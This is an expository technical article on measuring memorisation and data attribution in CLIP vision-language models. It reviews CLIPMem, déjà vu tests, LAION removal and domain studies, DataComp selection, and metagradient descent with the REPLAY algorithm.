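Researchers measure memorisation directly by retraining. They train one CLIP model with certain pairs and another without them, then compare the two models' outputs for those pairs. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) used this design to define CLIPMem, a measure of how strongly a CLIP model memorises a training pair.

In attribution terms, CLIPMem measures *self-influence*, the effect of a training pair on the model's output for that same pair. The removal test on MS COCO instead measured effects on held-out validation pairs. Self-influence is narrower, but the measurement comes from trained models rather than a formula, so it could serve as ground truth for an attribution method's predictions of self-influence.

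### The definition

Let f be a model trained on the full dataset and g a model trained on the same data without the pair (I, T). Wang and colleagues first compute an alignment score for each model:

$$A(f,I,T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}_f(I',T')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathrm{sim}_f(I,t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\mathrm{sim}_f(i,T)\big].$$

The first term is the pair's cosine similarity, averaged over the random crops (and any caption variants) used in training. The second is the image's average similarity to the captions t of randomly chosen test pairs, and the third is the caption's average similarity to their images i. CLIPMem is the difference between the two models:

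$$\mathrm{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T).$$

Subtracting g's score is essential because an easy pair aligns well in any decent model, whether or not the model trained on it.

The averages over unrelated test pairs help cancel a general drift in cosine similarity, but subtracting two of them overcorrects. Suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.60 in f and 0.30 in g, and both averages are 0.05 in both models. CLIPMem is then 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Raising every similarity in f by 0.05 leaves f's softmax probabilities unchanged, but lowers the pair's alignment score in f to 0.65 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.45 and CLIPMem to 0.25. Subtracting half of each average would cancel the shift exactly.

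### Two models for 5,000 pairs

Following the definition literally would take a new model for every pair. Wang and colleagues instead divide the data into four groups and train only two models:

| Group | Pairs | In f's training set | In g's training set | Average CLIPMem on MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 65,000 | Yes | Yes | 0.016 |
| Candidates | 5,000 | Yes | No | 0.438 |
| Independent | 5,000 | No | Yes | Negative |
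| External | 5,000 | No | No | Similar to the shared pairs |

The two main models each have a ViT-Base image encoder and train on 70,000 pairs for 100 epochs in batches of 128, so they take the same number of steps. The average for the shared pairs is near zero, which suggests there was no overall drift between the models, since drift would have moved it.

Reversing the sign of the independent pairs' scores makes them usable too, so two models are enough to measure 10,000 pairs, and sixteen could cover all 75,000.

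The price is that a score no longer isolates one pair. If effects simply add up, and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of pair j on the alignment of pair i, the measured difference for candidate i is

$$a_{ii}+\sum_{j\in C,\,j\neq i}a_{ij}-\sum_{j\in I}a_{ij},$$

where C is the set of candidates and I the set of independent pairs. With random groups, the two sums roughly cancel for an ordinary pair, but they need not cancel for a pair with close relatives in the data.

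If a candidate has exactly one near-duplicate among the 75,000 pairs, there is an 87% chance that the duplicate is a shared pair. Both models then learn from it, and the candidate gets a low score, as it would if only that candidate were left out. There is about a 7% chance that the duplicate is another candidate, in which case the score includes the effect of both copies. In the remaining 7% of cases, only g trains on the duplicate. Leaving out the candidate should then matter a great deal, because it is the only copy in f's training set, but its score is near zero because g has learned the same thing from the duplicate.

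Seed noise also affects the scores. CLIPMem builds on SSLMem, an earlier measure for single encoders whose definition averages over training runs. The CLIPMem formula instead compares two particular models, and Wang and colleagues mention no repeated seeds for the scores. Pairs at the top of a list of 5,000 are therefore there partly because of the choice of seeds. The shared pairs can be used to estimate this noise without training more models, because both models trained on them and their scores should all be close to zero.

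The 500 models trained for a full linear datamodeling score would also provide a better measurement. Each pair is in the training sets of about 250 of them, so its self-influence is its average alignment in those models minus its average alignment in the other 250. The seed noise would be about sixteen times smaller than with one model on each side, and the effects of other pairs would largely average out because each subset contains different ones. However, these models are trained on only half of the data, so each pair probably affects them more than it would affect a model trained on everything.

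### A scale set by the two most extreme pairs

Wang and colleagues divide every score by the range, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the dataset. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes averages hard to compare between models. If one unusual pair widens the range by 7%, an average of 0.438 falls to 0.409, even though the other pairs' raw scores haven't changed. The biggest reduction they report from any training change is about the same size, from 0.438 to 0.411, and came from training with five captions per image written by GPT-3.5.

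(The description of the range is also incomplete. After the division, the highest and lowest scores must be exactly 1 apart. The highest candidate scores 0.91, which would put the lowest score at −0.09, but the independent pairs should score about as far below zero as the candidates do above it. The researchers probably normalised each group separately.)

Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which no pair was repeated. They trained two models for a single epoch on about 7 million pairs from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs and videos, with 50,000 candidates. The average score was 0.425, almost the same as after 100 epochs on MS COCO. Here too, the normalisation removes the scale, so the raw effect of one exposure could still be much smaller than that of a hundred.

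Even so, 0.425 is surprisingly high. If the 50,000 scores are roughly normally distributed, their range spans about 8.5 standard deviations, and the average is 3.6 standard deviations above zero. Training on a candidate once would then have produced a visible gain for nearly every candidate. A drift between the two models could produce the same average, and the average for the shared pairs in this experiment would show whether it did.

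### Wrong captions and hard pictures

The most memorised pairs on MS COCO have vague, wrong or useless captions, or pictures that are hard to interpret. One caption with a score above 0.89 is "I am unable to see an image above", evidently an annotator's complaint. The least memorised pairs have precise captions, such as one for a pink Hello Kitty microwave on a shop shelf. A low score means that g, which was not trained on the pair, matched it about as well as f did. The pair may still be useful for training.

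Looking at the top of a list is weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues also created wrong captions by shuffling those of 500 of the 5,000 candidates, then trained again. The shuffled pairs had an average score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the other candidates. This is the most convincing result about what CLIPMem detects, because the experimenters knew which captions were wrong and both averages come from the same model.

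The likely explanation is that a model can learn a correct match from other pairs that show similar things, but can learn an arbitrary match only from the pair itself. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) provides related evidence from CC3M, where clean pairs had higher average similarity than noisy ones early in training. Mislabelled samples also rank at the top by ECIF score.

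But the correctly captioned candidates score three quarters as high as the shuffled ones. After 100 epochs on 70,000 pairs, the model has memorised a lot about most of its training data, so a high score alone does not show that a caption is wrong.

### The text encoder and the image encoder

Wang and colleagues conclude that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder. They applied SSLMem to each encoder separately. SSLMem measures how much closer together an encoder places different versions of an input after training on that input. The candidates' average score was 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder.

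This comparison is not like for like, because the text versions were the five captions that different people wrote for a photograph, while the image versions were crops of a single photograph. The paper also reports the figures inconsistently. A later comparison with an image-only model gives 0.209 as the score of CLIP's *image* encoder. If that is correct, the order could be reversed.

The experiments with varied training data are also inconclusive, because on the reported figures, varying the text and varying the images helped about equally. Using five captions per photograph instead of one lowered the average CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423. Replacing the photograph with five generated images while keeping one caption lowered it to 0.424. Accuracy was 64.88% with five captions and 64.60% with five images, with stated uncertainties of about 0.8 points. The generated-image run also left out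 6,000 mis-captioned samples, which could have improved its result.

### Retraining without the most memorised pairs

Self-influence does not measure whether a pair helps or harms the rest of the model. To find out, Wang and colleagues removed between 50 and 3,200 of the most memorised pairs and retrained CLIP. As controls, they instead removed either random pairs or the pairs with the lowest similarity between image and caption.

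On MS COCO, leaving out the 100 most memorised pairs raised accuracy sharply, but accuracy began to fall as more were removed. Between 400 and 800 removals, it dropped below the accuracy after random removal. On a sample of CC3M, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removals. Removing pairs with low similarity also raised accuracy, but by less.

Their explanation is that the top of the list contains mostly wrong captions, which harm the model, while the pairs further down are unusual but correct and teach it about rare things. An experiment with an ordinary image classifier supports this. They flipped the labels of 200 CIFAR-10 training images, and accuracy peaked when they had removed about 200 of the most memorised images. A direct test on CLIP would repeat the removal with the 500 shuffled captions and check whether the peak moves accordingly.

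The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker. A hundred pairs are 0.14% of the training data, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the retraining with different seeds. They give the accuracy without removals as 63.11% ± 0.91% but do not explain the uncertainty. Another of their results suggests considerable noise. Choosing one of five captions at random in each epoch gave 62.44%, while using each caption in exactly 20 of the 100 epochs gave 64.88%. Random choice also uses each caption about 20 times, give or take 4, so the 2.4-point gap is hard to attribute to how the captions were chosen.

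The fluctuations at the start of the random-removal control curve could help show how much accuracy varies by chance, because a model trained without 50 or 100 random pairs is practically a repeat of the original run.

This experiment measures accuracy by linear probing, which trains a linear classifier with ImageNet labels on the embeddings of the finished image encoder. The test doesn't use the text encoder, so an improvement means that the image embeddings became more useful. Zero-shot accuracy or retrieval recall might have changed differently.

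The similarity control may also have been weaker than necessary. If the similarities came from a model trained on the candidate pairs, the memorised pairs would already look well matched. Using g's similarities would be fairer, since g was not trained on those pairs. If f aligns nearly all its training pairs well, the CLIPMem ranking may be little more than g's ranking reversed.

### The déjà vu test

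Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, also compare two models, but they measure what a caption reveals about its photograph. In one example, the caption of an MS COCO picture mentions only kitchen workers making dishes, but the picture also contains a ketchup bottle, a soda can and an apron. If the caption's embedding lies close to those of other photographs with the same objects, the model may have retained details the caption omits. It may instead have learned that kitchens usually contain such things, so the test needs a second model to distinguish the two explanations.

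The researchers train models A and B on separate random datasets of the same size. They take a caption from A's training set and let each model find the closest images in a third, public collection. An object detector lists what those images contain. Precision is the share of the listed objects that also appear in the original photograph, and recall is the share of the photograph's objects that appear in the list. The population precision gap is then

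$$\mathrm{PPG}=\Pr(\mathrm{prec}_A>\mathrm{prec}_B)-\Pr(\mathrm{prec}_A<\mathrm{prec}_B),$$

taken over pairs from A's training set. It is zero on average if neither model memorises anything.

The experiments are far larger than those with CLIPMem. The models were trained for 200 epochs on up to 50 million pairs from a filtered version of LAION, or up to 40 million from the picture agency Shutterstock. The LAION models were trained on 256 GPUs, and a run on 50 million pairs took about ten days. If that run used all 256 GPUs, it took about 61,000 GPU-hours.

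Memorisation fell as the training set grew but did not disappear. With 10 million pairs, the precision gap was 9.1% and the recall gap 9.2%, meaning that for every hundred captions, A beat B about nine more times than B beat A. Hiding a random 30% of the caption tokens during training reduced the gaps to 3.4% and 3.8%, and lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 24.1%.

Jayaraman and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.003 for these gaps, but they calculated them by resampling the pairs, not by training more models, so the figures exclude seed noise. If model A happened to turn out slightly better than model B, the gap would include that advantage. Testing captions from B's training set as well and averaging the two gaps would cancel that advantage without further training.

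The test is less informative about individual pairs. For the ten pairs whose captions were closest to a public image, the gaps in precision and recall could exceed 0.3. The researchers also ranked pairs by how many objects A identified correctly. This ranking favours pairs on which A did well by chance, so it would produce a positive gap even without memorisation.

The second model's training data is also entirely different from A's, so the test is further from leave-one-out than CLIPMem is. If ten photographs of a rare object are in A's dataset and none are in B's, the difference for any one of them reflects all ten. Jayaraman and colleagues removed duplicates beforehand, because a copy in both training sets hides memorisation and a copy in the public collection exaggerates it.

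### Measuring without a second model

*Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently* replaces the second model with a direct estimate of what anyone could infer from correlations in the data. The researchers checked this estimate against the two-model test, then applied the method to released models. They found that open-source models memorise some training samples, but less overall than the same models trained on a smaller subset of the data. The method makes it possible to test large models without retraining them, but without retraining, its scores are not ground truth.

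If chance alone decided which pairs went into the training set, average self-influence can be estimated from a single model, without retraining. The estimate is the members' average alignment minus that of the non-members, but it does not show which pairs the model memorised. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, by Gomez, provides a benchmark with the right structure for this comparison. It combines a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs with matched samples of members and non-members from the same DataComp pool. Gomez built it because most earlier tests took the non-members from a different dataset, so a method could succeed just by telling the datasets apart.

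The newest work, *MultiMem* (2026), keeps the two-model design and studies memorisation in models that combine audio, images and text. It describes CLIPMem as the only existing method for measuring memorisation across text and images.

### A test of predicted self-influence

Wang and colleagues did not compare CLIPMem with any attribution method. The comparison would take little compute, because two trained models already provide measured values for 5,000 candidates. An experimenter would use an attribution method to predict each candidate's effect on its own alignment, then correlate the predictions with CLIPMem. Gradient-based methods can use the alignment score directly, but they would need a smooth substitute for the object counts in the déjà vu test.

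TRAK might do worse here than in the removal test. Its score contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct match. Once a model has memorised a pair, p is close to 1 and the factor is close to 0, so the most memorised pairs could get some of the lowest scores. TRAK normally averages over models trained on random subsets, many of which lack the pair, which should reduce the problem. The denominator that Park and colleagues dropped could also matter more here than it did on CIFAR-2, because its correction is largest for pairs with unusual gradients.

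Training a second pair of models with new seeds would show how well any method could predict CLIPMem scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, even perfect predictions of the average effect would correlate with either set at only about √0.5, or 0.71. The baseline should be each candidate's image-caption similarity in a model that never trained on it, because wrong captions already have low similarity to their images in that model.

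## Retraining on LAION after removing images similar to the test sets

LAION-400M has about four thousand times as many pairs as MS COCO, so a removal test on it deletes millions of pairs instead of hundreds. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran such tests to find out why CLIP recognises sketches and paintings so much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet. One possible reason is that LAION contains many pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. The researchers used similarity to the test set as the attribution score, deleted those pictures, retrained CLIP and measured its zero-shot accuracy.

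### A threshold for each test picture

The similarity s of two images was the cosine similarity of their embeddings in a separate CLIP model, ViT-B/16+. Captions played no part.

To decide which LAION images were too similar, the researchers used ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs as a yardstick. For each test picture t, they found the similarity of the closest ImageNet photograph,

$$\theta_t=\max_{x\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x),$$

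and deleted every LAION image x with $s(t,x)>\theta_t$. Suppose the closest ImageNet match for a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.55. Every LAION image that scores above 0.55 with that sketch is then deleted, whether there are two of them or two thousand. They also added the ImageNet photographs to LAION, with captions of the form "a photo of a violin". After that, the closest training image to each test picture was exactly as close as in ImageNet.

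Before removing images similar to the test sets, they removed near-duplicates from LAION to save computation, which reduced it from 377 million images to 200 million. A model trained on the smaller set reached 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for a published model trained on the full set. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) similarly kept 63% of a LAION dataset after deduplication, because earlier work had found that keeping 60% to 80% worked best.

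### Accuracy after the deletions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 model from scratch for 32 epochs on each pruned dataset. All six test sets use ImageNet's classes. Each accuracy below is the percentage on the test set used to choose which images to delete.

| Test set | Contents | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 8,342,783 | 50.21 | 44.78 |
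| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 5,735,749 | 72.90 | 69.48 |
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary photographs | 377,340 | 68.66 | 68.62 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newer set of ordinary photographs | 274,325 | 59.70 | 59.84 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in odd positions or from odd angles | 266,025 | 43.99 | 43.73 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard classifier finds hard | 138,852 | 23.33 | 22.99 |

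The number of deletions varies so much because ImageNet contains few drawings. A sketch usually has no close match there, so its threshold is low and many LAION images exceed it. LAION had a closer match than ImageNet for 97% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, but for only 15% of the ImageNet validation photographs.

Deleting 4% of the data lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 percentage points. Deleting the 12.4 million images similar to any of the six test sets lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on sketches and 5.0 points on ImageNet-R. Results were similar when the researchers left out the added ImageNet photographs.

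These drops are real but small compared with the advantage that the similar images were meant to explain. A classifier trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's lead over such a classifier fell from about 36 points to about 31 after the deletions.

The paper reports no repeated seeds, but its own results allow a rough estimate of the noise. Four of the deletions removed at most 0.2% of the data, so those four runs are practically repeats of the unpruned run. Across the five models, the standard deviation is 0.33 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.19 on ImageNet-R and 0.69 on ObjectNet. The drops on sketches and renditions are far larger than this, while the changes in the other four rows of the table are not. (The paper says that the four small deletions changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms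 on every test set. In fact, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 3%, from 43.99% to 45.33%, after the deletion of images similar to ImageNet-V2. This is probably noise too.)

The experiment did not include a control with 8.3 million random images removed. However, the model trained without the images similar to sketches scored 59.52% on ImageNet-V2 and 44.12% on ObjectNet, almost the same as before the removal. A general shortage of data would have lowered those scores too.

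Before the retraining, similarity seemed to have a much stronger influence on accuracy. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of sketches with near-copies in LAION. But objects that people often draw probably have more neighbours on the web and are also easier to recognise, so the correlation would exist even if the closest neighbours contributed little. *GUDA* similarly argues that CLIP similarity, when used as an attribution score for generated images, measures association rather than the effect of removing data.

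### Larger cuts, with a random control

The researchers did include random deletion in an experiment with much larger cuts. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million of the 200 million images, choosing them at random, from the most similar to a test set down, or from the least similar up. Removing the most similar images lowered accuracy much faster than random removal. Removing the least similar ones had little effect until fewer than 100 million images remained.

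The experiment also tested data selection. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to the six test sets averaged 50.71% accuracy, compared with 50.67% for one trained on all 200 million. When the researchers chose the closest 100 million from LAION-400M before removing duplicates, the average was only 48.67%, probably because many of the chosen images were near-copies of each other.

The other 100 million images still have some use. On MNIST and SVHN, two sets of pictures of digits, the pattern reversed in several cases, with accuracy falling when the researchers removed the images least similar to ImageNet's test sets and rising when they removed the most similar ones. A score for usefulness to ImageNet classes is therefore a poor predictor of usefulness for recognizing digits.

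### Removing a whole visual domain

Removing images similar to the test sets left most of LAION's sketches and paintings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how many remained and then trained CLIP without them.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The annotator judged mainly by texture, which is fine-grained in natural images and flat or simplified in renditions. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set strict thresholds, so that on a validation set 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. The classifiers identified 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images, or about 16 million, as renditions. After the earlier study's largest deletion, 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were still renditions, so that study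 had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions.

The strict thresholds produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The datasets leave out all images that the classifiers labeled with low confidence, including more than half of the natural ones.

The researchers then trained ViT-B/32 models for 32 epochs on several datasets of 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, because nearly all contained some images from the wrong domain. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

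| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random subset of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random subset of the same size. On natural images, it was slightly more accurate than the random-subset model. This pattern hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images.

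The random subset controls for the amount of data, but LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with drawn elements, which could also help a model recognize renditions. The rows with replaced images are a better comparison because those datasets lack the ambiguous images too, yet training on them restores the lost accuracy. Even in this comparison, the added renditions may also have shown objects that were rare among the photographs, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each domain.

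Errors in the classifier would have the opposite effect. On a separate test set, about 5% of the images it accepted as natural had a different label, so LAION-Natural may contain up to 3 million images that are not clearly natural. With no renditions at all, accuracy could be lower than 17.81%. The researchers again report no repeated seeds, but the gap of more than 20 points is far larger than the seed noise seen in the earlier study.

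### Why a small removal and a complete one differ

The two studies reach different conclusions about why CLIP recognises renditions, but their measurements are compatible. The close neighbours of a sketch are only a small part of the data from which CLIP can learn about sketches. After 8.3 million images similar to ImageNet-Sketch were deleted, 8.9 million remained with a similarity within 10% of the threshold. ImageNet contains only 131,000 images in that range. A model that never trains on a pencil drawing of a violin can still learn what violins look like from photographs and what pencil drawings look like from thousands of other sketches.

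A simple invented curve makes the effect visible. Suppose n million interchangeable renditions raise accuracy on renditions by

$$g(n)=\frac{24\,n}{n+2}$$

percentage points. With all 16 million, the gain is 21.3 points. Deleting a quarter of them reduces it by only 0.8, because the remaining 12 million teach nearly the same thing. Deleting all of them costs the full 21.3.

Adding up scores for single pairs can't predict both the loss from deleting a quarter of the renditions and the loss from deleting all of them. At n = 16, adding or removing one rendition changes accuracy at a rate of 0.15 points per million. This predicts a loss of 0.6 points for deleting a quarter, close to the true 0.8, but only 2.4 points for deleting all 16 million, about a ninth of the true loss. TRAK computes its scores from models trained on random subsets of the data. A random half would put n at 8, where the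 rate is higher. The predicted loss for the whole group would then be 7.7 points, which is still far too low.

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether adding up single effects underestimates or overestimates the effect of a group. A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), reports that a group of related examples usually has a larger effect than the sum of its members' single effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) warns that adding up the influences of near-duplicates overestimates their joint effect. Both can be true of the same data, depending on where one measures the single effects. On the curve above, removing one rendition from the full set has a small effect, so the sum is too low. Adding one rendition to a set that has none gives a gain of 12 points per million, and multiplying that rate by 16 predicts an impossible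 gain of 192 points.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* proposes adding a term for each pair of examples in a group, so that overlapping examples count for less. The method had the best results on five of seven tasks when used to choose data for instruction tuning of language models. Pairwise terms probably would not be enough for millions of renditions. In the invented example, the rate at which accuracy changes falls by a factor of 81 between no renditions and 16 million, so a correction based on how two examples interact near one end of that range would not be accurate near the other.

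Additive scores may still be useful for ranking groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that predicted and actual group effects were correlated even when the predictions had large errors. If every website in LAION contributed renditions with about the same overlap, the summed scores would understate all their effects by a similar factor and could still rank the websites correctly. The ranking would fail for a website with unusual content, whose pairs have few substitutes elsewhere.

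### When part of a group matters more than the whole

Overlap between similar examples is one reason why the effects of deleting examples individually do not add up to the effect of deleting them together. Another is that examples can counteract each other. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes this for linear regression and calls it cancellation, meaning that deleting a group has a smaller effect than deleting only some of its members.

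Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found what looks like an example in CLIP. They used much smaller datasets than LAION, which let them control which objects appeared in which style. Their main experiments combined ImageNet photographs and captions with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes as photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles. They trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on datasets of comparable size and plotted averages over three seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of classes.

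| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of DomainNet classes outside the tested group | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of both the tested group and the other DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Leaving out the sketches of the tested classes lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Leaving out all DomainNet sketches lowered it by only 14.2, so keeping just the remaining sketches was slightly worse than keeping none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut: if every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of classes, the model may label any new sketch as one of them. To test this, they replaced the remaining sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports the explanation.

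An attribution score for one of the harmful sketches would therefore depend on which other sketches were in the training set. A sketch of some other object might help as another example of the style if the training set also included sketches of the tested classes, but it could reinforce the shortcut if those were missing.

The table also shows that training on clip art, paintings and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% without any DomainNet sketches. Training on all the other styles did not help with the quick doodles, on which the models still failed. Kempf and colleagues obtained consistent results with two larger sets of web captions, CC3M and CC12M, and with other image encoders.

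On LAION, how much renditions helped also depended on the other training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, models trained on larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The models apparently learned about objects from the natural images, so they had less to learn from the renditions.

### Consequences for testing attribution scores on web data

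At this scale, a typical single training pair has a tiny influence on an aggregate output. The drop of 5.43 points on ImageNet-Sketch is a net loss of about 2,760 correct answers out of 50,889, or one for every 3,000 deleted images, even though these were the images most similar to the test set. The standard deviation between near-identical runs corresponds to about 170 test pictures, so the effect of one ordinary pair on overall accuracy is too small to measure with any realistic number of repeated runs.

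A linear datamodeling score would not reveal the effect of a domain either, because random halves of the deduplicated LAION contain almost equal numbers of renditions. Each half has 8 million of the 16 million, give or take about 2,000, and on the invented curve a difference of 2,000 renditions changes accuracy by a thousandth of a point.

Neither LAION study compares its deletions with those that a gradient-based method such as TRAK would choose. The earlier study shows that removing images chosen by similarity can have a larger effect than removing the same number at random, at least for the larger cuts. On MS COCO, deleting the nearest neighbours had a much smaller effect than deleting the same number of pairs chosen by TRAK. If the same were true on LAION, deleting 8.3 million pairs chosen by TRAK would lower accuracy on sketches by considerably more than 5.4 points, and deleting near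 neighbours would be a poor way to measure how concentrated the influence is.

That comparison would take two training runs, one without TRAK's top 8.3 million pairs and one without 8.3 million random pairs. Both could be compared with the published result if the training set-up was the same. With a standard deviation of about 0.33 points per run, a difference of 1 point between two runs would be just over two standard errors. Computing the gradients of 200 million pairs would probably be harder than the training. A second useful experiment would be to remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the renditions and compare each loss with the sum of the scores, to find where the sum stops predicting the loss.

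The 28 or so models in the study of renditions took about 8,000 GPU-hours, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that earlier work offers no tractable way to test CLIP after selectively removing particular knowledge. Unlearning, which modifies a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, is a substitute that takes less compute. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) compared it with retraining by training CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, with and without a group of classes. The researchers then applied unlearning to the full model to remove the same classes, and adapted both this model and the one trained without them using several few-shot methods. The aggregated results were similar. This supports using unlearning in place of retraining to remove whole classes, but similar average accuracy does not show that the two models give similar outputs for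 individual pictures.

Another approach keeps the training data unchanged and selects the test cases. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP only on combinations of concepts that never occur together in its pretraining data. This requires no new training run, so it works for models of any size. But some combinations are missing from web data because they are strange or hard to describe, and a model might do badly on them even if its training set had included a few examples.

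## Training CLIP on DataComp pairs chosen by gradient-based scores

A selection test trains CLIP on the highest-scoring pairs and measures what it gains, whereas a removal test measures what it loses without certain pairs. DataComp suits selection tests because it fixes the pool of pairs, the model and the training recipe. In 2025, metagradient descent had the highest reported average score at DataComp's small scale, and Filter Like You Test had the highest reported ImageNet accuracy at the medium scale. Both methods use gradients to score pairs.

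### A benchmark in which only the data varies

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its smaller scales use random subsets of this pool, down to 12.8 million pairs. In the filtering track, participants submit a list of pairs from the pool. They may list a pair more than once but may not change the architecture, the optimiser or the number of training steps. A second track also allows data from outside the pool.

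At every scale, training processes as many samples as the pool contains, counting repeats, so training on a tenth of the pool means ten passes over that tenth. When Gadre and colleagues trained on random subsets containing 1% to 75% of the pool, larger subsets always did better, so repetition alone does not help. The whole pool is therefore a harder control to beat than a random subset the size of the selection.

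The trained model is then evaluated on 38 tasks without further training. Most are classification tasks, including ImageNet, six variants of it, and datasets of satellite images, traffic signs and tissue samples. Flickr30k, MS COCO and WinoGAViL involve retrieval or association instead. The final score is the unweighted average over all 38 tasks, so these three make up only 8% of it.

DataComp's rules forbid any use of the test images, and the organisers removed near-duplicates of them from the pool. But participants may use the class names and training sets of the same tasks. They can therefore tune their selection to ImageNet using the more than one million labelled photographs in its training set, and still report zero-shot accuracy, because CLIP itself never trains on those photographs.

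Simple filters already help. At the small scale, training on the whole pool gives an average score of 0.132 and an ImageNet accuracy of 2.5%. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest image-caption similarity, as measured by one of OpenAI's CLIP models, raises these figures to 0.173 and 5.1%. The models are weak, and random guessing accounts for part of their average score. Three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing on those alone would contribute 0.039.

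### The derivative of a whole training run

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of training data as an optimisation problem. Let z contain one weight per training pair, let A(z) be the model trained with those weights, and let φ(A(z)) be that model's loss on some target data. The *metagradient* is the derivative of φ(A(z)) with respect to z. Its entry for a given pair is the rate at which the target loss changes as that pair's weight increases.

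Like MAGIC's scores, a metagradient follows the actual training run. If each training step turns the state $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial z}=\sum_t \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,z)}{\partial z}.$$

The first factor measures how much the final loss depends on the state after step t, and the second measures how much the weights z affect that step. The calculation works backwards from the end of training.

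In an invented two-step example, a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the loss on a training example with value x is ½(θ − x)². Step 1 trains on example A, with value 1, and step 2 on example B, with value 3, both at a learning rate of 0.5. This moves θ to 0.5 and then to 1.75. The target loss is ½(θ − 2)², whose slope at 1.75 is −0.25. Giving B slightly more weight moves θ at a rate of 1.25, so B's metagradient is −0.25 × 1.25 ≈ −0.31. For A, the calculation goes back through step 2, which halves any earlier change in θ, and then through step 1, where A's weight moves θ at a rate of 0.5. A's metagradient is therefore −0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ −0.06. Both metagradients are negative, so slightly more weight on either example would lower the target loss.

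### REPLAY and smooth training

The backward calculation uses the state of training at every step, in reverse order. A run at DataComp's small scale has 3,125 steps. Each state is the model's weights plus two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight. With about 150 million weights and four bytes per number, each state takes 1.8 gigabytes and the whole run takes 5.6 terabytes.

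REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few training states and recomputes the rest. They fix the data order and every other random choice, so restarting from a saved state reproduces the later ones. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides it into k parts in the same way, and repeats this with the last part until it holds k consecutive states in memory. After computing the derivatives for these steps, it deletes their states and moves on to the steps before them.

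REPLAY needs about $k\log_k T$ stored states and $1+\log_k T$ passes through training for a run of T steps. With k = 15, three levels are enough for 3,125 steps, so REPLAY stores about 45 states, or 81 gigabytes, and goes through training about four times. The derivatives take further computation because every training step includes a gradient, which the algorithm must differentiate.

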